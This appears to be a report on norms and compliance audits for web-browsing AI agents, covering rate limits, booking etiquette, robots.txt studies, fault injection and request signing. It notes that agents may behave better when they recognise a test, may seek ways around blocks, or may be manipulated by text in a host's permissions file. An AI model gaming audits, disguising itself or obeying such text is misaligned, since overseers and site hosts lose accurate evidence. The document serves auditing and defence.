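| Disclose your identity | Every request carries the operator's name and a contact address, where a person replies within one working day | Includes browsers and scraping services that the operator rents | The user's name can stay private | Request headers, and a monthly test message to the address | Stop the agents that fail to do this until the operator has fixed them |
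| Release unused bookings | An agent holds one place for each thing the user wants, and cancels it within five minutes of learning that the user no longer needs it | All hosts together | A backup that the user has approved, with an end time | A record of when the agent made, used or cancelled each booking | Cancel at once, and pay any fee the delay caused |
| Give up in time | After three failed attempts at a step, or when the user's deadline passes, the agent sends no more requests for that task | Attempts by every layer of software, including reworded searches | One request to check whether an order or payment went through | The number of attempts, and the agent's report to the user | End the task automatically, and correct the retry settings |

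The numbers are only starting points. Two requests a second suits the town library, but if 10,000 users shared that allowance at a national retailer, each could load only one page every 83 minutes. The operator therefore has to set higher limits for large hosts. Writing down the reason for each limit lets someone else check the operator's judgment.

Software can apply most of these clauses without the model's help, but the booking clause needs both software and the model. The software needs a shared record of bookings across all restaurants, because each restaurant sees only one booking, which looks normal. Only the model can recognise that "let's have Italian instead" means the user no longer needs a table at the steakhouse.

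### How clauses fail

An operator can get around a limit on each agent by adding agents, so these clauses apply to the operator's whole fleet. But if a company sells agent software that customers run on their own computers, each customer may count as a separate operator. Then 5,000 customers could each send the same host two requests a second, or 10,000 in total, without anyone breaking the fair-share clause. The company can reduce this risk by setting low default request rates and giving every copy a common product name, so that hosts can count the copies together.

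An operator can also obey a clause's wording and defeat its purpose, for example by exploiting a definition. Kozak (2024), in *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My*, suggested that a dispute involving Perplexity might depend on what "crawler" means in RFC 9309, since a company can accept every rule for crawlers and deny that its program is one. Operators can exploit numerical limits too. If a rule limits how long an agent can hold a restaurant table, the agent can cancel its booking every four minutes and immediately rebook, so no single hold lasts long but nobody else can get the table. Stating the purpose beside the clause, in this case keeping tables available to other diners, can help, as can measuring the total time each table was unavailable.

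Emergencies seem to call for an exception to the limits, and it works better when it applies to an operator's whole fleet than to each agent separately. Suppose a wildfire breaks out and 50,000 people ask their agents whether the road out of town is open. If every agent may ignore its limits, the county's website will probably fail when people need it most. Under a fleet-wide exception, the operator fetches the page once a minute, shares it with all 50,000 users and shows them when it was last updated. An urgent need that affects only one person, such as finding a pharmacy open at night, rarely takes more than a few requests, so the operator can keep a small part of each host's request budget free for such cases.

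Some hosts will make unreasonable demands. A server might send a Retry-After of one year by mistake, or a shop might write in its file that agents MUST recommend its own brand. Marro and colleagues warn that a hostile site could use the sentences in agent-permissions.json to manipulate an agent, and advise treating those sentences as untrusted text. An operator could let a host use its file to restrict the agent's task on that site or attach conditions to it, but never to give the agent a new task or control what it does elsewhere. If an agent can't accept a condition, it should leave and tell its user. If a public body blocks agents from notices it has a duty to publish, a person can challenge the block, but the agent should not get around it.

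### Fixed rules or judgment

AI developers are moving towards judgment rather than strict rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. Anthropic also generally prefers judgment in its constitution, though it acknowledges that rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder to talk a model out of. Judgment handles cases such as the blind user on a site whose terms ban all automation, where a fixed rule to obey the terms would stop the agent from reading a page aloud.

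But general guidance may not settle the cases where judgment matters most. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. An agent sharing a host's capacity often faces such a conflict, because the user wants an answer now and the host wants fewer requests.

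A more basic problem with using judgment to set request rates is that the model can't see the fleet's total request rate. Poor judgment is also slow to correct because the developer may have to retrain the model, while the operator can change a wrong number in a rule within minutes.

OpenAI said in March 2026 that its Model Spec deliberately combines several kinds of guidance because different parts of a model's behaviour need different treatment. Operators can likewise divide these norms between software and the model. Software should enforce request rates, waiting times, identification and retry limits, because it can count them and the harm comes from the total. The model can judge whether a user still needs a booking, whether a task fits what a site is for, and whether a refusal written in ordinary language applies to it.

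When the model's judgment and the software's limit differ, the stricter one should apply. The model may send fewer requests than the software allows, for example because a notice on a site's home page warns that its server is overloaded, but it should not be able to send more. Some users will therefore wait longer than necessary. For an important job, a person at the operator can raise the limit, and the log should record who did so and why.

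### Norms to leave unwritten

Writing a norm down can weaken it. Suppose human visitors to a forum each read about 20 pages a day, and its owner publishes a daily limit of 1,000 to stop the worst scrapers. If 50 operators treat that limit as an allowance, the forum could serve them 50,000 pages a day without anyone breaking the rule. The owner still needs the limit, because some operators would take even more without it. But the expectation that visitors take only what they need can't be written as a single number, since one task may need three pages and another 200.

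Some courtesies also depend on nobody being entitled to them. A volunteer who maintains open-source software may spend extra time on a newcomer's first bug report. If the project made this a rule, every agent would have a reason to present its user as a newcomer, and the volunteer would have to check whether that was true. It is better for the project to let the volunteer decide when to give extra help, and for agents not to ask for it.

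A host should not try to list every acceptable purpose either. According to the audit that Chowdhury cites, publishers who use robots.txt against commercial training crawlers also shut out archives and researchers, because the file can't distinguish between them. A longer list of purposes would help these groups, but it would still leave out uses the host had never considered, such as a teacher's agent checking the links in an old lesson plan. The host would probably welcome that agent if it made a few dozen requests, slowly and under its operator's name.

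## Testing whether agents comply

An operator's rules and settings show how it intends its agents to behave. Checking whether they do requires comparing the requests that reach a host with the rule the agents were supposed to follow. Researchers have done this mostly for robots.txt, because its rules are public and ordinary server logs contain most of the evidence. Their studies give a reasonably good picture of who complies, but also show that audits can easily mislead.

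### Three rules on a university website

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) collected 40 days of logs from 36 websites at Duke University in early 2025 for *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. The logs included 130 bots that gave a recognisable name. On one site with heavy bot traffic, staff also replaced robots.txt every two weeks with a stricter version. They first asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, then let most of them into only one section of the site, and finally banned those same bots from every page. Eight bots, mainly from search engines, were exempt from the last two rules.

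A bot's score for the delay rule was the share of gaps between its requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. Its score for each of the other two rules was the share of its requests that went to permitted pages, which always included robots.txt. The table gives average scores for seven of the nine types of bot, with busier bots counting for more.

| Type of bot | Wait 30 seconds | One section only | Total ban |
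|---|---|---|---|
| SEO crawlers (which collect data on search rankings) | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Fetchers (which load link previews, for example) | 93% | 28% | 38% |
| Search engine crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Headless browsers (which run without a visible window) | 4% | 28% | 1% |
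| All nine types | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as the rules get stricter. The bottom row fits that conclusion, but the three scores measure slightly different things. A visitor that made only one request counted as fully respecting the delay, and many bots already left 30 seconds between requests before the rule appeared. PerplexityBot scored 93% for the delay without significantly changing its pace. Under the total ban, a bot that read robots.txt nine times and then opened one forbidden page would score 90%.

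Two of the AI categories also complied more under the total ban than under the partial one. The AI assistant scores come from a single bot, ChatGPT-User, which went from 13% to 100%. The order of the tests could explain these increases. A bot working from an old copy of robots.txt would have treated the whole site as open when the partial ban began, but its old copy would already have excluded most of the site when the total ban began. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once a week, so old copies were probably common. An auditor can avoid this problem by restoring the open version between tests or varying the order across sites.

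### Why a smaller study found better compliance

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, set up two small websites whose robots.txt files banned AI crawlers from every page, one with an asterisk, which covers all crawlers, and the other by naming each AI crawler. Nine AI crawlers visited without prompting in the six months to March 2025, and seven obeyed. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and ignored it, but ByteDance had not promised to comply. ChatGPT-User once visited without reading the file. The researchers could not explain this, since it obeyed when they asked ChatGPT to open the sites. Apart from that visit, every bot whose company had promised to comply did so.

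The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kim and colleagues included scraping tools, headless browsers and many other programs whose makers had not promised to comply, and these lowered the averages. Among the six AI bots with results in both studies, Amazonbot, ChatGPT-User, ClaudeBot and GPTBot complied fully with a total ban in both, and Bytespider complied in neither.

The exception is Applebot, which obeyed Liu and colleagues' files but scored only 4% at Duke. According to Apple's documentation, Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot if a file names Googlebot but not Applebot. Duke's file did that and allowed Googlebot. Applebot was therefore probably behaving as documented, although RFC 9309 would have put it under the asterisk rule. An auditor who finds a violation should check the operator's documentation before deciding what caused it.

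Liu and colleagues found much worse behaviour among smaller companies. They tested 23 third-party crawlers that fetch pages for apps in ChatGPT's store. Twenty never requested robots.txt, and only one reliably obeyed it. A host that judged AI traffic by the best-known companies' crawlers would miss this behaviour.

### Coded pages and deliberate faults

Chen and colleagues asked AI services questions about pages on two websites that the researchers controlled. This avoided two problems with studying ordinary logs, where researchers have to wait for bots to visit and then mostly trust the names the bots give. They ran the tests between 15 September and 10 November 2026, with at least three runs for most conditions.

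Each service received web addresses containing a tag unique to that service, so the log showed which service had caused a request even if the client posed as an ordinary browser. Each page also contained codes that nobody could guess, so an answer with the right code proved that the service had read the page. If the service later answered correctly when asked for a different code from the same page, and the log showed no new request, it must have kept a copy.

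The researchers also used *fault injection*, making a server fail on purpose to see how clients respond. They returned errors, dropped connections and redirected clients in an endless loop. The table shows how the services' fetchers behaved when a developer used them through an API.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name given | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | An ordinary browser's |
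| Requested robots.txt | No | Yes | No request traced to it |
| Median requests per question | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Requests after a 500 error | 3 to 8 | 1 | 5 to 7, overlapping |
| Redirects followed in an endless loop | 1 | 9 | 57 to 77, overlapping |
| 503 with a ten-second Retry-After | Retried too soon | Did not retry | Sent overlapping requests |
| 429 with a ten-second Retry-After | Did not retry | Did not retry | Sent overlapping requests |

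Chen and colleagues give the range for OpenAI after a 500 error as 3 to 8 in their main results but 3 to 4 in an appendix, so the correct range is uncertain. Under either range, OpenAI's fetcher retries after a server error. xAI's fetcher sends several requests whether or not anything has failed.

None of the three services waited ten seconds and then retried. Anthropic's fetcher did not retry at all, so ignoring the header added nothing to the host's load. It was Anthropic's users who were affected, because the service stored the failure and did not check the page again for up to about 11 hours, even though the page had recovered. An auditor should therefore record what a client did after a refusal as well as whether it used the header.

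Both sites' robots.txt files allowed everything, so this experiment shows which fetchers request the file but not whether they would obey a ban. A fetcher that never requests the file is unlikely to obey a ban, unless it gets the file from another of its company's bots. Claude-User read the file before its first page and again after 60 to 70 minutes, so a new rule could take about an hour to reach it.

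In the two earlier studies, ChatGPT-User, one of the busiest fetchers on the web, requested robots.txt and obeyed total bans. OpenAI no longer promises this, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, reported in August that new data showed the fetcher reaching sites that disallowed it. Hosts can therefore no longer rely on the 2025 results for this fetcher.

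### Stored copies

OpenAI reused cached pages across users for about 30 minutes, and Anthropic and xAI did so for a day or more. This spares hosts many repeat fetches.

Reusing these copies also defeats publishers' rules for freshness. Chen and colleagues served pages under 19 cache settings, which made no difference to how OpenAI and xAI behaved. On public pages that set a time limit for reuse, 76% of Anthropic's answers came from a copy older than the limit. None of the three API fetchers checked whether a page had changed before downloading it again. After a newspaper corrects an error, people's answers may therefore still use the old version the next day. A publisher that charges for each fetch is paid once, however many answers use the page.

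Because these services share copies, they would score well on an audit that measured only load and poorly on one that measured only obedience to headers. An audit should report the two results separately. Most hosts would probably welcome a shared copy of an old recipe, but an outdated copy of a flood warning page could hurt someone.

### How to run an audit

An operator can combine these methods to test its own agents before release. A test site with a few dozen pages is enough to begin with.

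1. *Decide what counts as a breach.* The auditor needs a precise clause, with its scope and exceptions, before looking at any results.
2. *Make pairs of pages.* The two pages in a pair should have similar content and equally visible links, but robots.txt should allow one and forbid the other. If the agent opens only the allowed page, it has probably followed the rule. If it opens neither, the test has failed, because the agent may simply have had no interest in them. Running the same task with both pages allowed shows how often the agent would have opened the forbidden one anyway.
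3. *Put a unique code on every page and a unique tag in every address.* A forbidden page's code may appear in an answer without a matching request in the log. The agent then got the text another way, such as from a stored copy or a scraping service.
4. *Inject faults.* The server can return a 429 with a ten-second wait, a 503, a 403 or an endless redirect. To test bookings, it can record a table and then drop the connection. A second booking means that the agent retried without checking.
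5. *Run many copies at once and count their requests together.* If 20 agents should send two requests a second between them, the auditor adds up the requests from all their addresses. Refusing one of the 20 then shows whether the other 19 also slow down.
6. *Repeat the tests.* The auditor should vary the task, the wording and the time of day, and run everything again after each change to the model or its software.

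Auditors should wait at least 24 hours after a new robots.txt rule is added before counting breaches, because the standard lets crawlers use a cached copy of the file for that long. They should also repeat tests, even within one study. Anthropic's fetcher reused pages marked "no-store" on 15 October 2026 but fetched them afresh from 17 October, so a team that stopped testing on the 16th would have published an outdated result.

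A delivery network can also interfere with a test. When Chen and colleagues cut off a response partway through, Cloudflare replaced it with an error message on one of their sites. On their other site, which had no delivery network, fetchers received the incomplete page. Testing both kinds of site helps separate the client's behaviour from the network's.

The auditor has to read the host's rules correctly too. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) first reported that 25.2% of popular websites with a readable policy blocked GPTBot. That figure was too high because it counted 715 sites that refused to serve robots.txt as blocking every crawler, whereas RFC 9309 treats such a file as missing. The corrected figure was 16.8%. An auditor who made the same mistake would accuse crawlers of breaking rules that do not exist under the standard.

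Audits also use shared resources, so they should not overload other people's sites. Chen and colleagues caused faults only on their own servers. When they checked public sites, they chose ones whose robots.txt files allowed the fetchers, and visited each homepage once every ten minutes for a day.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose an agent completes 100 independent trials without a violation. If its true violation rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^100. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest rate that the trials leave plausible at 95% confidence:

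(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

An agent that breaks the rule in about 3% of tasks still has roughly a one in 20 chance of completing a 100-task audit without a violation. For large audits, the violation rate that would go undetected this often is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks.

| Trials without a violation | Highest plausible violation rate | Violations in 10,000 tasks at that rate |
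|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 6,300 |
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Three test runs can reveal a habit, such as sending six requests for every question, but they are unlikely to reveal rare lapses. An operator with 10,000 tasks a day needs thousands of trials to test for any violation that could do serious harm. It can run them cheaply on a test site because most don't need a person watching.

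The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated trials often are not. Suppose an auditor runs ten trials on each of ten sites. If the agent always makes the same choice on a given site, the 100 trials amount to only ten independent ones, and the highest plausible rate is 26%. Adding sites and varying the tasks would then help more than repeating the same trials.

The result also applies only to the conditions tested. An agent that passes 3,000 trials with easy tasks may still look for a way around a block when a user insists on an answer. In the laboratory games, agents that shared well when resources were plentiful often failed under scarcity. The trials should therefore give the agent a reason to break a rule, by including tasks it cannot finish otherwise.

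### Working out who sent a request

The sender of a request chooses the name in its User-Agent header, so anyone can claim to be Googlebot. Senders have a good reason to do this, because many sites admit Googlebot and refuse other bots.

Kim and colleagues looked for impostors by checking which network each request came from. If one network sent more than 90% of a bot's traffic, they treated requests under that bot's name from other networks as suspicious. This flagged requests for 18 bots, but few requests overall. They flagged 33 of 9,103 requests for Googlebot and 381 of 15,132 for the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu. The true numbers may be higher, because the university had already filtered out some impostors. But some flagged requests may be genuine, since a company can use more than one network.

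A host has better ways to check a name. *Explaining verified bot* (Rijo, 2026) lists three: the domain name system, a published list of the operator's network addresses, and a cryptographic signature. Address lists work well for a crawler in a fixed data centre but fail for a browser agent on its user's laptop, because the laptop's address belongs to a home internet provider.

### How Web Bot Auth works

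Web Bot Auth is the leading proposal for signing requests. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other at a fixed location on its own domain. The client signs each request with the private key, and the host fetches the public key to check the signature. Only someone with the private key could have made a signature that passes this check.

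*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the technical details, including a Signature-Agent header that gives the host the location of the public key. The signature covers the site's name and has an expiry time, so a site that receives a signed request cannot reuse it to impersonate the operator elsewhere.

A valid signature proves which operator's key signed the request, but not that a language model is choosing the actions. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a simple script can use the same identity. The difference matters little to an overloaded server, which does the same work for both. A more serious gap is that an operator can leave the signature off when its agent misbehaves, so a missing signature does not prove that the request came from someone else.

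Signatures would be more useful to auditors if operators also stated what they planned to do. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a file in which an operator gives its identity, purpose and expected request rate. A host could then compare the declared rate with its own log.

### Privacy and adoption

A company's signature shows which company's agent is visiting without necessarily revealing the user. Someone who runs a personal agent with its own key has less privacy, because every site would see the same key and could link the visits to one person.

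Hosts also want to distinguish between the users of a shared agent, so that they can block one who tests stolen passwords without blocking everyone else. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that sites can now act on one account behind a shared agent using a Hashed User ID, a scrambled code that stands for the account. The code lets a site recognise a returning user who never logged in. If every site received the same code, sites could also combine their records on that user. An operator could prevent that by giving each site a different code, and could limit tracking further by changing the codes every month, but a blocked user could then return when the code changed.

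*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) compares Web Bot Auth to a passport and suggests that it could lead to a two-tier web, with wide access for identified agents and restrictions on anonymous ones. People have good reasons to read anonymously about subjects such as an illness or a legal problem. A host can protect them by asking for identification only when an agent browses faster than a person might, or before an action such as a purchase.

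Few agents sign their requests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found only one that did, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Six used browser-like names and home or local network addresses, which made them look like people. Sixteen had no clear public statement about robots.txt, tests meant to keep bots out, or how they reached websites. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports DataDome's finding that Meta began signing some requests from Muse and Meta-WebIndexer around 12 October 2026, but that few of their requests carried a signature by the end of the month. A host that refused unsigned agents today would turn away nearly all agents, including many that behave well.

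*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), which covers sites that show agents and people different content, calls an agent's honest declaration of its name "a liability for everyone else" until agents can prove what they are. An auditor should save the page that the agent received, because an agent that appears to ignore a notice may have been served a page without it.

### Who should do the auditing

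| Source of evidence | What it shows | What it misses | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's log | Every request to that host, and how the server coped | What the same fleet did elsewhere, and why it came | The host may want a reason to block or charge |
| Operator's log | The whole fleet, its retries and the tasks behind them | Harm to other visitors, and requests that bypassed the log | The operator wants a clean record |
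| Outside auditor's tests | How several operators behave under the same conditions | Everyday use, unless someone shares logs | The auditor may depend on whoever pays |

Operators should audit themselves first, because only they can count their whole fleet of agents and correct a fault the same day. Others should audit them too, because even an honest operator will find nothing wrong in its proxy's log if its sub-agents bypass the proxy.

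An outside auditor can check an operator's log against the logs of a few hosts. Suppose the operator's log leaves out 5% of the fleet's requests. If the auditor picks 60 of the fleet's requests at random from the hosts' logs and looks for each in the operator's log, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will be missing. The method works only for requests that the hosts can attribute to the fleet, so signatures would make it much stronger. The auditor needs the time, host, status code and task number for each request, but does not need to read what the user asked.

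Many published compliance figures come from companies that sell bot controls. TollBit sells a paywall for bots, and its *State of the Bots* for the first half of 2026 has a section on bots that bypass robots.txt. Known Agents, which sells tools for identifying bots and managing robots.txt, tracks compliance across more than 5,000 websites in *The Agentic Web Index*. Cloudflare, which accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler in 2025, sells blocking services and employs one of the two people who wrote the Web Bot Auth draft. These companies can see far more traffic than a university can, but they gain customers when bots look badly behaved. Their figures are useful for deciding what to test, and are good evidence when other people can repeat the method, as they can with Cloudflare's trap websites.

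Even an unbiased figure needs a clear denominator. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ChatGPT-User обошёл robots.txt на 54% проверенных страниц*, reports that ChatGPT-User bypassed robots.txt on 54% of the pages checked, in data on European sites. This percentage is a poor measure of load because a page fetched once counts as much as a page fetched 1,000 times. It also doesn't show that OpenAI broke a promise, because the company had already warned that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User.

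### What an audit can miss

Disguised traffic is the largest gap in any study of host logs. Named bots made only 42% of the page visits that Kim and colleagues recorded, and the rest came from a mixture of people and disguised bots. Operators that name their bots honestly may also be more likely to follow other rules, so the compliance of named bots probably overstates that of disguised bots.

xAI's fetcher shows how hard disguised traffic can be to trace. Its 8,286 requests came from 7,774 addresses on about 1,260 networks, and Chen and colleagues could connect them only because they had tagged the web addresses themselves. An ordinary host would have seen thousands of unrelated visitors using ordinary browsers. Of 100 requests that the researchers checked by hand, 62 came from internet or phone providers, so a list of data-centre addresses would not have caught most of them either.

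Agents may also behave better when they recognise a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars for years ran software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution until they ended. A new website full of artificial text and strange codes is easy to recognise, and an operator could treat it differently without the model's involvement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that services may apply other policies to established sites, and they found one such difference. By late October, Anthropic's fetcher was respecting "no-store" on their own sites but did so inconsistently on a public data service, and they could not tell why. Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by asking established hosts to add a few coded pages to their sites and by copying tasks from real use.

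Some breaches leave no trace a host could recognise, such as holding a spare booking, repeatedly downloading the same library within the limit, or reading a menu to resell tables.

To find requests that are allowed but wasteful, the auditor has to compare an agent's requests with what the task needed. The operator can take a random sample of finished tasks and count the pages the agent opened but did not use, the bookings it cancelled late and the files it downloaded twice. If a typical task uses three pages and the agent opens 40, something is wrong even if every request was allowed. Identifying waste takes judgment, because some searches are wasteful only in hindsight. Two people should therefore review the same sample separately and see how often they agree.
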